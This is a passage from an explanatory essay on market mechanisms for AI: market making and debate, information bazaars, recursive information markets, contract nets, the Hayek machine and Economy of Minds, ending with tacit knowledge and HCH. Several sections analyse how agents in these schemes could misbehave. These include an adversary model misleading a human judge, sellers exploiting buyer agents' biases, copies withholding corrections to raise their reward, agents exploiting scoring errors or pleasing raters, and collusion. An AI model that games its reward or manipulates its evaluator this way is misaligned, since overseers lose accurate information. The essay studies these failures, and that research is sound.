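| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, and Llama 70B gained 17 on TruthfulQA. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, including four of the five tests for each of the two open GPT models. Gho and colleagues found that medium-sized models gained most. They suggest that small models can't make good use of the arguments, while large ones are either right more often at the start or too confident to change their answers. If so, the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

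It is also doubtful how much of the gain came from anything resembling a market. The researchers instructed the trader to shift the probability but did not train it, so it had no reward to pursue. The market maker had no person's final belief to predict. A model that gets up to ten attempts may also improve by thinking again, and a comparison with its first answer can't rule this out. Debate is a better comparison, and market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more on its own starting point.

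The same model played both roles, so the trader had no private facts to contribute. The experiment shows that review by an opponent often helps a model use what it already knows, but it does not test whether a market combines dispersed knowledge.

### Information for sale

A market has to pay people to get the facts they hold. This is hard because of what economists call the buyer's inspection paradox, which goes back to Kenneth Arrow. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to buy it. If the hospital porter offers to sell the city "something important about North Bridge", the city can't judge a fair price, but if he explains what it is, the city can use it without paying. The city's earlier promise to pay for useful facts works only if people like the porter trust the city to pay afterwards.

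In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) suggested that AI agents could solve the problem because they can forget. They built a simulated marketplace, the Information Bazaar, in which a person gives a buyer agent a question and a budget. The buyer agent posts a request on a bulletin board. Vendor agents search the documents they are allowed to sell and reply with offers, each containing a full passage and its price. The buyer agent reads the passages and pays for those it wants. The marketplace then erases the rest from the buyer agent's memory, and the person sees only what the agent bought.

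Agents could buy passages from 725 research papers about language models, and each of the 110 test questions had one passage known to answer it. GPT-4 bought only the right passage 17 percentage points more often when it could read passages before buying, rather than just the titles of the paper and section. The gain was 18 points for Llama 2 and 5 for GPT-3.5. Reading passages first also improved the final answers for the same spending, as judged by GPT-4, which agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. When agents couldn't read passages first, answers stopped improving after about 50 credits, roughly the price of five average passages.

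The buyer agent also splits questions. After its first purchases, it can post requests for answers to follow-up questions and use the replies to improve its original answer. The bazaar therefore combines top-down splitting with a market, since the asker chooses the questions and the vendors choose what to offer. In this version, though, vendors search for passages that match the wording of a request, so if the city asks about traffic near South Bridge, they may find the fact about tall coaches but probably not a note in the hospital's files about moving a department.

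Prices play very little part in the experiment. Each passage's price was based on how often other researchers had cited the paper's first author, and vendors could not change it. The results therefore show that AI buyers can recognise useful information, but not that a market would price it correctly or lead anyone to gather more.

The solution also depends on whoever controls the agent's memory, because a vendor who lets a buyer's agent read a document must trust the marketplace to delete it from that memory. Even if the deletion is perfect, the buyer can learn something from whether the agent bought the document. If the city's agent would buy a contractor's accounts only when they revealed a problem, the city can infer from the agent's decision not to buy them that they probably revealed none.

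### Paying for the missing correction

A buyer who has read a document still doesn't know what the seller left out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses a small example to show why this matters.

Suppose the joint on South Bridge has a 10% chance of failing this year, and a seller knows two facts about it. The first, a report of fresh cracks, would alone raise a buyer's estimate to 40%. The second, a test which found that most of the cracks are only in the paint, partly corrects this, so that both facts together give 20%. A logarithmic score measures the value of a forecast. A buyer who gave failure a probability of *x* scores log *x* if the joint fails and log(1 − *x*) if it doesn't.

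If the joint fails, the crack report alone improves the buyer's score by log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39, using natural logarithms, while the report and the test together improve it by only log(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69. A seller whose pay depends on this improvement will keep quiet about the test.

Nobody knows in advance whether the joint will fail, so it is also worth averaging over both outcomes. The buyer who has seen only the crack report thinks that failure has a 40% chance, and values the report at

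0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31.

Someone who knows both facts puts the chance of failure at 20%, and can see that the report alone is worth

0.2 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.05.

| What the seller reveals | Buyer's estimate | Gain if the joint fails | Average gain, as the buyer sees it | Average gain, knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack report only | 40% | 1.39 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
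| Crack report and test | 20% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

So the buyer would pay most for the offer that leaves her slightly worse off than buying nothing would. The crack report is genuine, and inspecting it more closely would not help.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose to let the buyer's agent return to the market before deciding whether to buy the crack report, because other sellers may have information that bears on that decision. Somebody else who knows about the test can then earn money by selling that information to the agent. The agent may consult the market again about whether to believe the test, and so on down to a fixed depth.

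The simplest way to arrange this is to use what the agent buys at each level only for the decision one level up, but this can lose information needed for the final decision. In another of their examples, a person can eat raw legumes (toxic), rice (not very healthy) or boiled legumes (the best option). At the first level, sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. At the second, someone offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses this last fact only to choose which of the others to buy, the person doesn't have it when choosing a meal, and so avoids the legumes and eats rice. The refunded invoice could be lost from the tree of additions in the same way.

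In the recursive inspection protocol, the agent keeps everything it has bought for use in all later decisions. It decides on the deepest offers first, while it can still see everything on sale at the levels above. It then works upwards and makes the final choice using only the information it has bought.

The paper proves that an agent who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer should expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that obeys the same payment rule. The result assumes an ideal reasoner who updates probabilities perfectly. It also takes the offers as given, so it doesn't show that anyone will offer the correction or charge a reasonable price for it. The agent's purchases need not look best in hindsight, because it would always have been cheaper to make the same choice without buying the information that led to it. A working server runs the protocol, but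 the paper reports no trials of how well people or models do with it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a related mechanism for training AI models that extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of a model add information one after another. At the end, the person judges how much each addition improved the decision, given everything that came later, and each copy receives that amount as its reward.

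In the bridge example, suppose one copy reveals only the crack report and the next reveals the test. The first copy's reward is −0.05. The second lowers the estimate from 40% to 20% and earns 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.09. The first copy would have earned 0.04 by revealing both facts, so it now does better to include the correction. In equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent.

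This still doesn't guarantee the best information, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose that one fact shows option B to be better than option A. A second fact, which costs little to present, seems to refute the first. A third would show that the refutation is wrong, but presenting it costs 100, and choosing the right option is worth only 1. The first copy predicts the refutation and predicts that nobody will pay to answer it, so it never mentions the first fact, and the person chooses A. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the loss can never exceed this "cost of defense", but they have not proved it. Even if they did, the guarantee would be weak for subjects where answering a one-sentence misleading objection takes a month of testing.

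### Who the customer is

An ordinary prediction market pays out on whether an event happens, so a trader who has fooled everyone else still loses money if the event goes the other way. Hubinger's market pays out on what one person believes. This is unavoidable for questions such as which transit plan is better, because no event will settle them in time. But a predictor can then forecast the person's belief perfectly and still give the wrong answer to the question.

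Hubinger acknowledged that even after hearing every counterargument, a person might find some false argument more convincing than any true one. He thought the danger was probably smaller than in debate, because the adversary can bring up any position, not just two, but he did not hold this view strongly.

In the critic's example, a person wants the sum of 100 numbers, which is about 1,000. The adversary tells her that it picked two at random and got 20 and 30, so the total should be about 25 × 100 = 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest. Hubinger answered that a later statement could expose the trick, so the adversary would gain nothing from it in the long run. That is true only if the exposure fits into the space allowed and the person is still paying attention. Another reader pointed out that the adversary might find a first statement that convinces the person and persuades her to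 stop reading.

In the bazaar, a seller has to persuade only the person's agent, not the person herself. Rahaman and colleagues found several weaknesses that a seller could exploit. When they showed models the same three passages in every possible order, Llama 2 favoured whichever came last, GPT-3.5 tended to avoid the first, and even GPT-4 had a slight bias. Llama 2 also seemed to count a very low price against a passage. GPT-3.5 often bought two passages that gave the same information in different words at the same price, unless the researchers had it simulate an argument between one character who wanted the best information and another who wanted to save money. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may be harder to exploit, but sellers' agents will have improved as well.

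Some questions also take people far longer to settle than any training run can allow. One participant in the discussion of market making imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. Centuries later, people still disagree about parts of the answer. If training stops after a fixed number of statements, the predictor learns to predict whatever a person thinks at that point. If training uses only questions that people do settle, the developer has to hope that the predictor will generalize correctly to harder ones. Hubinger said nobody could yet tell what a model would do in that case. The developer could not easily check, because there would be no settled human view to compare with the prediction.

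## Markets for dividing work among AI agents

Agents can also use prices to decide who does each part of a job, by bidding for tasks or for the right to take the next step. Computer scientists were designing such schemes by 1980.

### Contract nets and computational markets

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how computers in a network could divide work by something like tendering. A computer with a task to assign, called the manager, announces it to the others. Those that are free and able to do it send bids, and the manager awards the contract.

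Smith's example is a network of sensors that maps traffic across a region. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it broadcasts a request for signal data. Only nodes with a sensor in a certain area should reply, and each bid should list the bidder's position and sensors. Node 42 replies with its position and three sensors, and node 25 gives it a contract to use two of them. Sensor nodes choose to bid to the nearest manager they have heard from, and managers such as node 25 choose bidders that cover their area with a good mix of sensors.

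The manager needs no register of who has which sensor, but it still has to know what data to ask for.

A bid in a contract net has no price and only describes what the bidder can do. Smith thought a single number was not enough even to show how urgent a task is, because nodes may disagree about what is important, and importance may have more than one dimension. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too. This produces the same sort of tree as question decomposition, except that the answerers help decide who answers what.

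Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, added prices and drew openly on Hayek. In their design, processor time and storage have owners, who charge programs for using them. Programs pass the costs on to whoever they serve and may add a royalty. To use resources sensibly, a program only has to make sure its output sells for more than its inputs cost. They expected operating systems with fixed rules to manage large, mixed networks very badly. In a market, thousands of programmers could each build their knowledge of which of their own jobs mattered most into their programs' trading decisions.

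Citing Coase, they argued that accounting and negotiation add too much overhead to very small tasks, so they did not want markets everywhere. They predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

In 1993 Michael Wellman took an approach closer to Lange's. His market-oriented programming sets up an artificial economy of programs, computes the prices at which supply matches demand for every good, and uses the resulting trades as the plan. He applied it to moving goods through a transport network.

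### The Hayek machine

In all these schemes, somebody has to define the tasks or goods. The computer scientist Eric Baum wanted the steps of a solution to come out of the market itself. His Hayek machine, first described in 1996 in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, is a population of small programs that trade the right to act on a puzzle.

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version. In each auction, every agent works out what moves it would make and how much the resulting position would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and makes its moves. It then receives the next winner's bid and any reward from the puzzle. Agents with enough money create altered copies of themselves and take a share of the copies'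 profits. Agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital disappear.

The design requires everything to have an owner, who can refuse to sell. The winner of an auction owns the whole puzzle until the next sale. The owner can keep it by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself. John Holland's earlier classifier systems also used bids and payments, but many rules could be active at once and share the reward. A rule could therefore make money by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action did harm.

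Baum and Durdanovic tested what happens without secure ownership by drawing the winner at random, with chances in proportion to the bids, so an owner could lose the puzzle to a lower bidder. These runs never solved a block-stacking puzzle with more than six blocks and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

The design also requires that trade neither creates nor destroys money. Suppose a bug gives sellers 6 whenever buyers pay 5. Two agents can then sell the puzzle back and forth, gaining 2 in total per round trip without getting closer to a solution. More than once, bugs in the code did let agents create money, and cooperation on the puzzles disappeared. When a tax on computing instead drained money too fast, the economy collapsed, leaving almost random agents.

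If everything has an owner, trade is voluntary and conserves money, and agents trade only at a profit, a new agent can make money only by increasing the total reward from the puzzle. Baum published a formal result on this in 1998. The abstract, which appears in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), compares the result to the first theorem of welfare economics, which says that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The agents in the Hayek machine start as random code and are far from rational, but those that overpay run out of money.

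The main test was Blocks World, in which the agents have to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time between three other stacks. They earn a reward only if the copy is correct when one of them declares it finished. The best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block stacks, with hundreds of agents taking turns on each puzzle. Other learning methods could handle stacks of at most eight blocks.

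The agents came to specialise without being told how to divide the work. A few removed wrong blocks from the copy, about a thousand tried different ways to add the right ones, and others declared the copy finished. This partly answers Wentworth's complaint that people have no general method for finding good splits, since selection found a good split here after about a week of computing and a few hundred thousand practice puzzles.

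The agents also had help from a hand-written function they could call to count the correct blocks. Without it, one version of the machine evolved a rough substitute and solved stacks of about 50 blocks. Another evolved the exact function, but the function ran so slowly that after a week that version could reliably solve only stacks of 20.

On Rubik's cube, the machine got about half the cube right and then stopped improving. In Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a jam, it solved 15 of the 40 commercial puzzles across all runs, but never more than nine in a single run. Progress stopped when the next useful piece of code was too long to find by making random changes.

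### Economy of Minds

A language model can write a whole new strategy at once, which makes that last obstacle less serious. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt Baum's market with language models as the agents. Each agent has a fixed bid, some wealth, one prompt for deciding whether the situation calls for it (its trigger) and another for acting. At each step, every agent checks its trigger against the current state of the work, and the highest bidder among those whose triggers fit takes the turn.

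If the winner bids *b* and its action earns a reward of *r*, the wealth of the winner and of the previous winner changes as follows:

- winner: *W* ← *W* − *b* + *r*
- previous winner: *W*′ ← *W*′ + *b*

The first winner has no predecessor, so it pays the system. In most tasks, the only reward comes at the end and goes to the last agent to act.

Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier take one turn each on a maths problem, with bids of 3, 5 and 8. A correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one earns nothing.

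| Agent | Pays | Receives from the next agent | Gain if the reward is 10 | Gain if the reward is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 | 5 | +2 | +2 |
| Executor | 5 | 8 | +3 | +3 |
| Verifier | 8 | nothing | +2 | −8 |

When the answer is right, everyone gains, and the gains total 7, which is the reward minus the 3 that went to the system. When the answer is wrong, the verifier takes the whole loss, even if the mistake was in the plan, because the planner and executor have already sold their work at a profit.

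The planner and executor can still lose money later. If the loss makes the verifier bankrupt, the system deletes it, restores the other agents' earlier wealth and runs the task again. Suppose the next-highest bidder for the last step offers only 4. The executor now pays 5 and receives 4, so it loses 1 if its work keeps ending in failure. If the executor goes bankrupt too, the planner may have to sell to someone who bids less than 3. Nobody has to identify the agent that made the mistake, but it may take many attempts before that agent loses money for it.

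The population of agents changes between tasks. Agents pay rent at intervals, so those that never act eventually run out of money. A language model writes slight variations of the richest agents' prompts and corrected versions of prompts that failed. Qi and colleagues call copying successful agents "exploitation" and correcting failed ones "exploration".

The system sets each agent's bid, so the auction does not depend on agents' estimates of their own chances of success. When a new agent's trigger first fits a situation, the system sets the agent's bid just above the highest competing bid and never changes it. The newcomer therefore wins its first auction and gets at least one trial. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language models set bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, but the fixed rule worked best.

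These bids can still come to reflect value. If acting in some situation is worth 8 on average and the highest bid is 5, the winner makes a profit and copies of it enter with slightly higher bids. If the highest bid is 9, the winner loses money until it goes bankrupt. Let *V* be the most that any available agent could expect to receive for acting in that situation, β the highest bid among the agents that survive there indefinitely, and ε the largest amount by which a newcomer can exceed the existing bids. Qi and colleagues prove that, in the long run,

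*V* − ε ≤ β ≤ *V*.

The proof assumes that the same situation keeps coming up, that payoffs do not drift, and that the system has some chance of producing a nearly ideal agent whenever bids are too low. It therefore does not cover the changing conditions in which Hayek most expected prices to help. During testing, Qi and colleagues freeze the population and stop all payments, so the bids serve only as a fixed order of priority.

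### Results on five tasks

Qi and colleagues deliberately limited what each agent could do, to test whether a market could compensate. In mathematics, each agent could write only 64 to 256 tokens (fragments of words) per turn. In financial research, each agent could use only one of four tools. In the other tasks, each agent had a narrow role, such as planning or checking. They mostly compared the market with systems in which one agent could do the whole job.

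The tasks were competition mathematics (the MATH benchmark), questions about company filings, open-ended scientific problems, fitting a neural network's calculations to a chip, and writing a program to send data cheaply between cloud providers. The chip score is energy multiplied by delay, averaged over the best designs found for 24 parts of the network. Higher scores are better on the first three tasks, and lower scores are better on the last two.

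| Task | Market, mean | Market, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (%) | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9 for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research (%) | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0 for one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research (%) | 8.5 | 20.0 | mean 1.8 and best 5.0 for self-improving agents |
| Chip design | – | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
| Data transfer (dollars) | 673 | 657 | 930 for an evolving coding agent |

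The mathematics result shows why the mean matters. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the agents scored 15.9% before training. After training, their best run reached 57.0%, above the 51.9% officially reported for the same model without restrictions, but their mean was 43.9%, eight points below it. On average, the market overcame most of the handicap the researchers had imposed, but an asker who could use the model freely would have done better without the market. Google's Gemma-2-9B reached 45.1% after training, barely above the 44.3% for the unrestricted model.

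In the main comparison on financial research, the market scored 60%, while a group of debating agents and a set of self-improving agents each scored 50%. The test had only 20 questions, so the market's 10-point lead amounts to two questions. The scientific test also had 20 problems, and the best score was 20%, or four problems. Taking the best of several scores on such a small test is likely to overstate what the system can do.

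On chip design, where lower scores are better, the market's score was about half that of DOSA, a specialised method that uses no language model and scored 80.2. The market accounts for little of that improvement, because a single agent using the same language model already reached 43.1, and the market's score was only 9% lower.

The data-transfer result is the most convincing. The starting program cost about $1,035. The market reduced this to an average of $673 over three attempts, compared with $930 for the evolving coding agent, and needed only 30 rounds to the coding agent's 300. Repeated attempts by several agents do not alone explain the gain, because taking the best result from such attempts without market selection gave $999.

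Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time on the financial questions.

| Version | Mean (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Without auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Without copying successful agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| Without correcting failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, or about one question in 20, while removing the correction of failed agents lowered it by 26.5. This suggests that the system improves mainly by rewriting prompts based on past results, and that auctioning turns adds much less. On the mathematics problems, raising the rent tenfold or changing the size of the rewards lowered the mean score by only two to five points.

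Qi and colleagues present their market as an alternative to a central orchestrator, but they never compare it with an orchestrator that assigns turns to the same trained agents. That comparison would show directly how much the auction adds. The financial test without auctions comes closest, and its result suggests the difference could be small.

### How the agents came to divide the work

The researchers chose the starting roles, so they set the first division of labour themselves, whereas the specialists in Baum's machine had emerged from random code. The language-model market still changed how agents used their roles. In one early scientific problem about a superconducting device, agents with five different roles took ten turns, and a verifier checked the executor's work three times. A later problem about purifying proteins took only three turns, by a planner, an executor and an agent that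 wrote the answer.

Verifiers were still available for the later problem, but their triggers did not fire. By then the executor's prompt had grown from four general instructions to eight specific checks. These included comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the result back into the original equations. Giving the executor these checks resembles the merging of sub-agents that Anthropic now recommends. But the trend was not uniform, since another late problem again took ten turns.

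Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with all four financial tools would take over the market. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to one agent, while the populations of two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight. The researchers explain that the generalist's prompt had filled with general advice, while the specialists' prompts had become precise about a few common mistakes. For example, the agent that searched company filings learned to check that it had the right company, type of filing and financial year.

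Choosing agents this way takes a lot of reading. Fourteen agents were available for the protein problem, so three turns could require checking up to 42 times whether an agent's trigger fitted. An orchestrator would need to make only a few decisions, provided it knew what each agent could do.

### Dispersed knowledge and scored outcomes

Every agent in a given run of Economy of Minds uses the same language model, whose weights never change. The agents differ in their prompts, tools and maximum output length. In the mathematics test, they all work on the same problem. The financial agents find different documents, but only because the researchers gave them different tools. These results are therefore evidence that a market can coordinate specialised abilities, but they provide little evidence about whether it can draw out private facts.

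These results have more to do with Hayek's 1968 argument that competition discovers things nobody knew. No one could have predicted which version of the executor's prompt would do best, and the market kept those that led to rewards. It also repeatedly arrived at an efficient method, not supplied by the researchers, for arranging calculations on the chip. But engineers already knew that method, and the language model may have learned it from them.

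A market like this could in principle turn up a fact the asker had not thought to request, because agents decide for themselves when they have something to add. In the bridge example, a hospital's agent might recognise that the emergency department's move was relevant and bid for a turn.

Paying the hospital's agent properly is harder. It earns the next winner's bid, which is fixed, so unless the new fact changes who acts next, the agent earns the same whether the fact is decisive or useless. Over many similar decisions, useful facts would lead to more rewards, and selection could favour the agents that supply them, but the city closes these bridges only once. The agents in Baum's machine calculate a new bid for each position, so a useful fact could in principle raise the next bid immediately. But Baum and Durdanovic said they had not worked out how to make an economy in which agents buy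 and sell information.

Part of the difficulty is that these markets sell only one thing, the entire state of the work, which passes from one agent to the next. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) calls this a deep market. Only one agent can act at a time, and each bid has to cover the value of everything done so far. In an ordinary market, a cannery buying tin has to value only the tin, not the whole economy.

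Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a wide market instead, with many separate goods. Agents would buy only what they needed, and many could work at once. But the value of one good often depends on having another. For instance, a traffic forecast for South Bridge may be worth little without the height of the railway arch. Finding prices that balance supply and demand for many such goods can take an impractical amount of computation. It is also unclear how to divide ownership of something that agents can observe only in part. They assume that some method of finding these prices exists and leave these problems open.

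Agents with different owners might also collude. Qi and colleagues show that an agent that consistently bids more than its work is worth will eventually go bankrupt. A colluding group is harder to remove, because payments between its members cancel out. It can survive as long as it does not lose money overall to the rest of the market, and it may even become a monopoly.

All these markets also need a way to score the outcome. A computer can check a stack of blocks, a maths answer or the cost of a data transfer, but not a choice between two transit designs. If the asker paid according to a person's rating, agents would make money by pleasing the rater. Predictable scoring mistakes are much like the bug that pays sellers 6 when buyers pay 5, because both let agents make money without doing the work. Baum's agents learned to exploit such errors even though they began as random code.

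## Knowledge that its holder cannot put into words

The coach driver, the bridge inspector and the hospital porter each knew something they could have said in a sentence. If the city never hears it, that is because nobody asked for it or offered to pay. But people can't put everything they know into words, even when somebody asks the right question. A bus mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail and be unable to say what in the sound indicates it.

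The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognising a face. People pick out a friend in a crowd by the eyes, the jaw and much else, but they attend to the whole face and usually can't say which features they relied on. Polanyi described skills similarly, as following rules that the performer does not know as rules. He thought all knowledge has a tacit part, even in science, because someone who discovers a theory also combines scattered clues into a pattern.

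### Local facts and unstatable skills

The knowledge of time and place that Hayek described is often easy to state. A shipper who knows that a certain steamer has room for 200 tonnes on Thursday could put that in a telegram. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people can ride a bicycle, but none of them could teach it by letter.

| | Easy to state | Hard to state |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people know it** | which steamer has room this week | how one old engine sounds before it fails |
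| **Many people know it** | the boiling point of water | how to ride a bicycle |

Readers often treat dispersed and tacit knowledge as the same thing. *The tacit dimension and behavioural public policy* counts tacit knowledge as part of what Hayek meant by knowledge of time and place, which fits the example of the old engine but not that of the steamer. Reimers (2020), in *Spontaneous Order versus Central Planning*, separates the two, arguing that Hayek opposed central planning because knowledge is dispersed and Polanyi opposed it because knowledge is tacit. Hayek's own wording makes the ideas easy to confuse. He wrote of skills and techniques of thought in the 1930s and of "tacit knowledge" by the 1960s, but Oguz (2010), in *Hayek on tacit knowledge*, finds that he borrowed Polanyi's concept without accepting all its implications.

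An asker who lacks a local fact can ask a better question, attach more context or promise a reward, but none of these will enable a mechanic to write down how to diagnose an engine by its sound. Much of the evidence that splitting questions loses knowledge concerns things that somebody could have written down, such as the name of a data field. Tacit knowledge is a separate objection to splitting, and it would remain even if every orchestrator passed on everything it was told.

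### Ramanujan and the house numbers

Alex Zhu put this objection to defenders of HCH in 2019, using the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as the test case. The best-known story about how Ramanujan worked concerns a puzzle from *The Strand Magazine*, which Quanta Magazine (2016) dates to 1914. A street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered consecutively from 1. The solver must find the house for which the numbers to its left and the numbers to its right have the same sum.

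P. C. Mahalanobis, a fellow student at Cambridge, read a puzzle of this type aloud while Ramanujan was cooking. Ramanujan dictated a continued fraction, which is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on. It gave the answer for this street and for every longer street where the puzzle has a solution. Ramanujan explained that the solution was obviously a continued fraction, and that he then asked himself which one, "and the answer came to my mind".

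Call the number of houses *n* and the special house *x*. The numbers to the left of *x* add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *x*(*x* + 1)/2. These are equal when

*x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

Multiply both sides by 8, add 1, and write *a* for 2*n* + 1 and *b* for 2*x*. The condition becomes

*a*² − 2*b*² = 1.

So *a*²/*b*² is only slightly more than 2, which makes *a*/*b* a very good approximation to √2. The continued fraction for √2 supplies such approximations:

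√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Cutting it off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation.

| *a*/*b* | Houses in the street, *n* | Special house, *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3363/2378 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

Only one of these streets has between 50 and 500 houses, so the answer is house 204 in a street of 288. The numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706.

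The story is awkward for HCH. "Which continued fraction?" looks like a sub-question, but Ramanujan had no steps to report between asking it and knowing the answer, so an asker could not have handed any to someone else. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu imagined an AI that proves theorems by reasoning as Ramanujan did. If HCH is universal, it must know whatever that AI knows. Other mathematicians have since proved almost all of the nearly 3,900 results Ramanujan compiled, so Zhu accepted that explicit steps can check such results. But he doubted that such steps could have produced them, since he knew of no later mathematician who had worked in Ramanujan's style.

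### Another route to house 204

The puzzle is poor evidence for Zhu's challenge, because Mahalanobis had already solved it. In recollections published by IMSc, an Indian mathematics institute, he says he found the answer by trial and error in a few minutes. He also admits he has forgotten the details, and remembers the puzzle as being about two British officers lodging in different houses on a long street in Paris.

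A tree could use trial and error too. The asker gives each of the 451 possible street lengths, from 50 to 500, to a different copy, which works out *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and checks whether the result is a perfect square. Only the copy with 288 finds one, 41,616, which is 204². No copy needs any insight, and a reviewer can check each calculation in a minute or two.

This method finds one street, whereas Ramanujan's continued fraction covers them all, but ordinary methods can also give the general solution. The equation *a*² − 2*b*² = 1 is a case of Pell's equation, and its link to continued fractions is standard number theory. An experienced mathematician might spot the equation within a minute and think of continued fractions at once. Ramanujan had worked on continued fractions for years, so his speed may owe more to long practice than to a unique way of thinking. His famous remark that 1729 is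 the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways was probably from memory. Bruce Berndt, who worked through Ramanujan's notebooks, believes that Ramanujan had recorded the fact before he came to England.

Zhu's challenge is stronger for results that no one else was close to finding. A later proof shows that a route to the result exists, but whoever wrote it already knew what to prove. Suppose a new formula is 20 symbols long, with 30 choices for each symbol. There are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ candidates, so a tree that tried them all would never finish. It needs a way to pick the few worth trying, and Ramanujan could not explain how he did that.

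### Intuition as a long hidden calculation

The essay *Intuition* proposes that intuition and reasoning are the same kind of thinking, and that nearly all of its steps are hidden. Someone who catches a ball has in effect predicted its path without being aware of any calculation. Someone who reads "8 × 5" thinks "forty" but cannot observe how they got it. We call a result intuitive only if we can't justify it afterwards. A mathematician who feels sure of a conjecture will at first call that intuition, but if they find a proof two minutes later, they will cite the proof instead, although it played no part in the original feeling.

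On this view, Ramanujan's flash was an unusually long calculation of an ordinary kind. The essay calls the calculations that a mind runs without conscious steps its "primitives". A programmer may have a primitive for 2¹⁰ and think "1,024" at once, while other people double their way up from 2. Chess masters have primitives for judging a position. Explaining the flash this way removes the mystery but doesn't help HCH much, because a tree can divide work between primitives but can't divide a primitive itself. The person who has the primitive can't see its steps.

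The tree could try to build new primitives, but people mostly acquire them through talent and long experience. People often say that mastering a field takes 10,000 hours, though according to the essay this is probably not literally true. In a tree of 15-minute workers, 40,000 copies would spend the same total time, but each would start fresh, so none would become a master. Some learning takes place in any tree, but far less than when one person works on a subject for years.

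The other option is to fill the tree with copies of someone who already has the skill. If every copy were Ramanujan, any of them could answer "Which continued fraction?" in one step and send the answer up in words. HCH can therefore use tacit knowledge that its copies already have, provided that a few minutes and a small part of the problem are enough to trigger it. The tree cannot easily gain a skill that none of its members had.

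Iterated amplification loosens this limit somewhat, because a trained model can answer in a single call a question that used to take a tree of subquestions, which amounts to a new primitive. But to learn Ramanujan's skill this way, the model would first need a tree that could find such formulas slowly.

### Working backwards from a mind that works

One reply in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* suggests that if the theorem-proving AI already exists, HCH could study it, work out why it succeeds and then reason the same way, without having to invent the method itself.

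According to the same reply, the tree probably could not do this on the slightly larger budget that universality allows. If the number of steps needed to understand a tangled program grows with the square of its length, an AI that uses 10,000 steps would take 100 million to understand. The reply suggests that the number could grow faster than any fixed power of the length. The tree might also need new theory to make sense of what it saw. For example, it might have to understand how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, since the AI may use some rough version of this to decide which proofs to try.

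Another suggestion is to reject any program that the tree cannot understand within its budget. This may be safer, but it discards the skill that the tree was supposed to match.

Christiano answered that a tree may rely on an intuition simply because it works. The asker can delegate the question "How often has this process been right before?" and, if the record is good, trust the process on new cases without anyone having to know how it finds its answers.

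Even when a process has a good record, there is one doubt that more evidence of the same kind cannot remove. Suppose the tree starts with three hypotheses about a process that outputs mathematical claims, then checks 20 of its claims and finds them all true.

| Hypothesis | Before the checks | After 20 true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Its claims are always true | 20% | 80% |
| Its claims are true only where the tree can check them | 5% | 20% |
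| Half of its claims are true | 75% | almost 0% |

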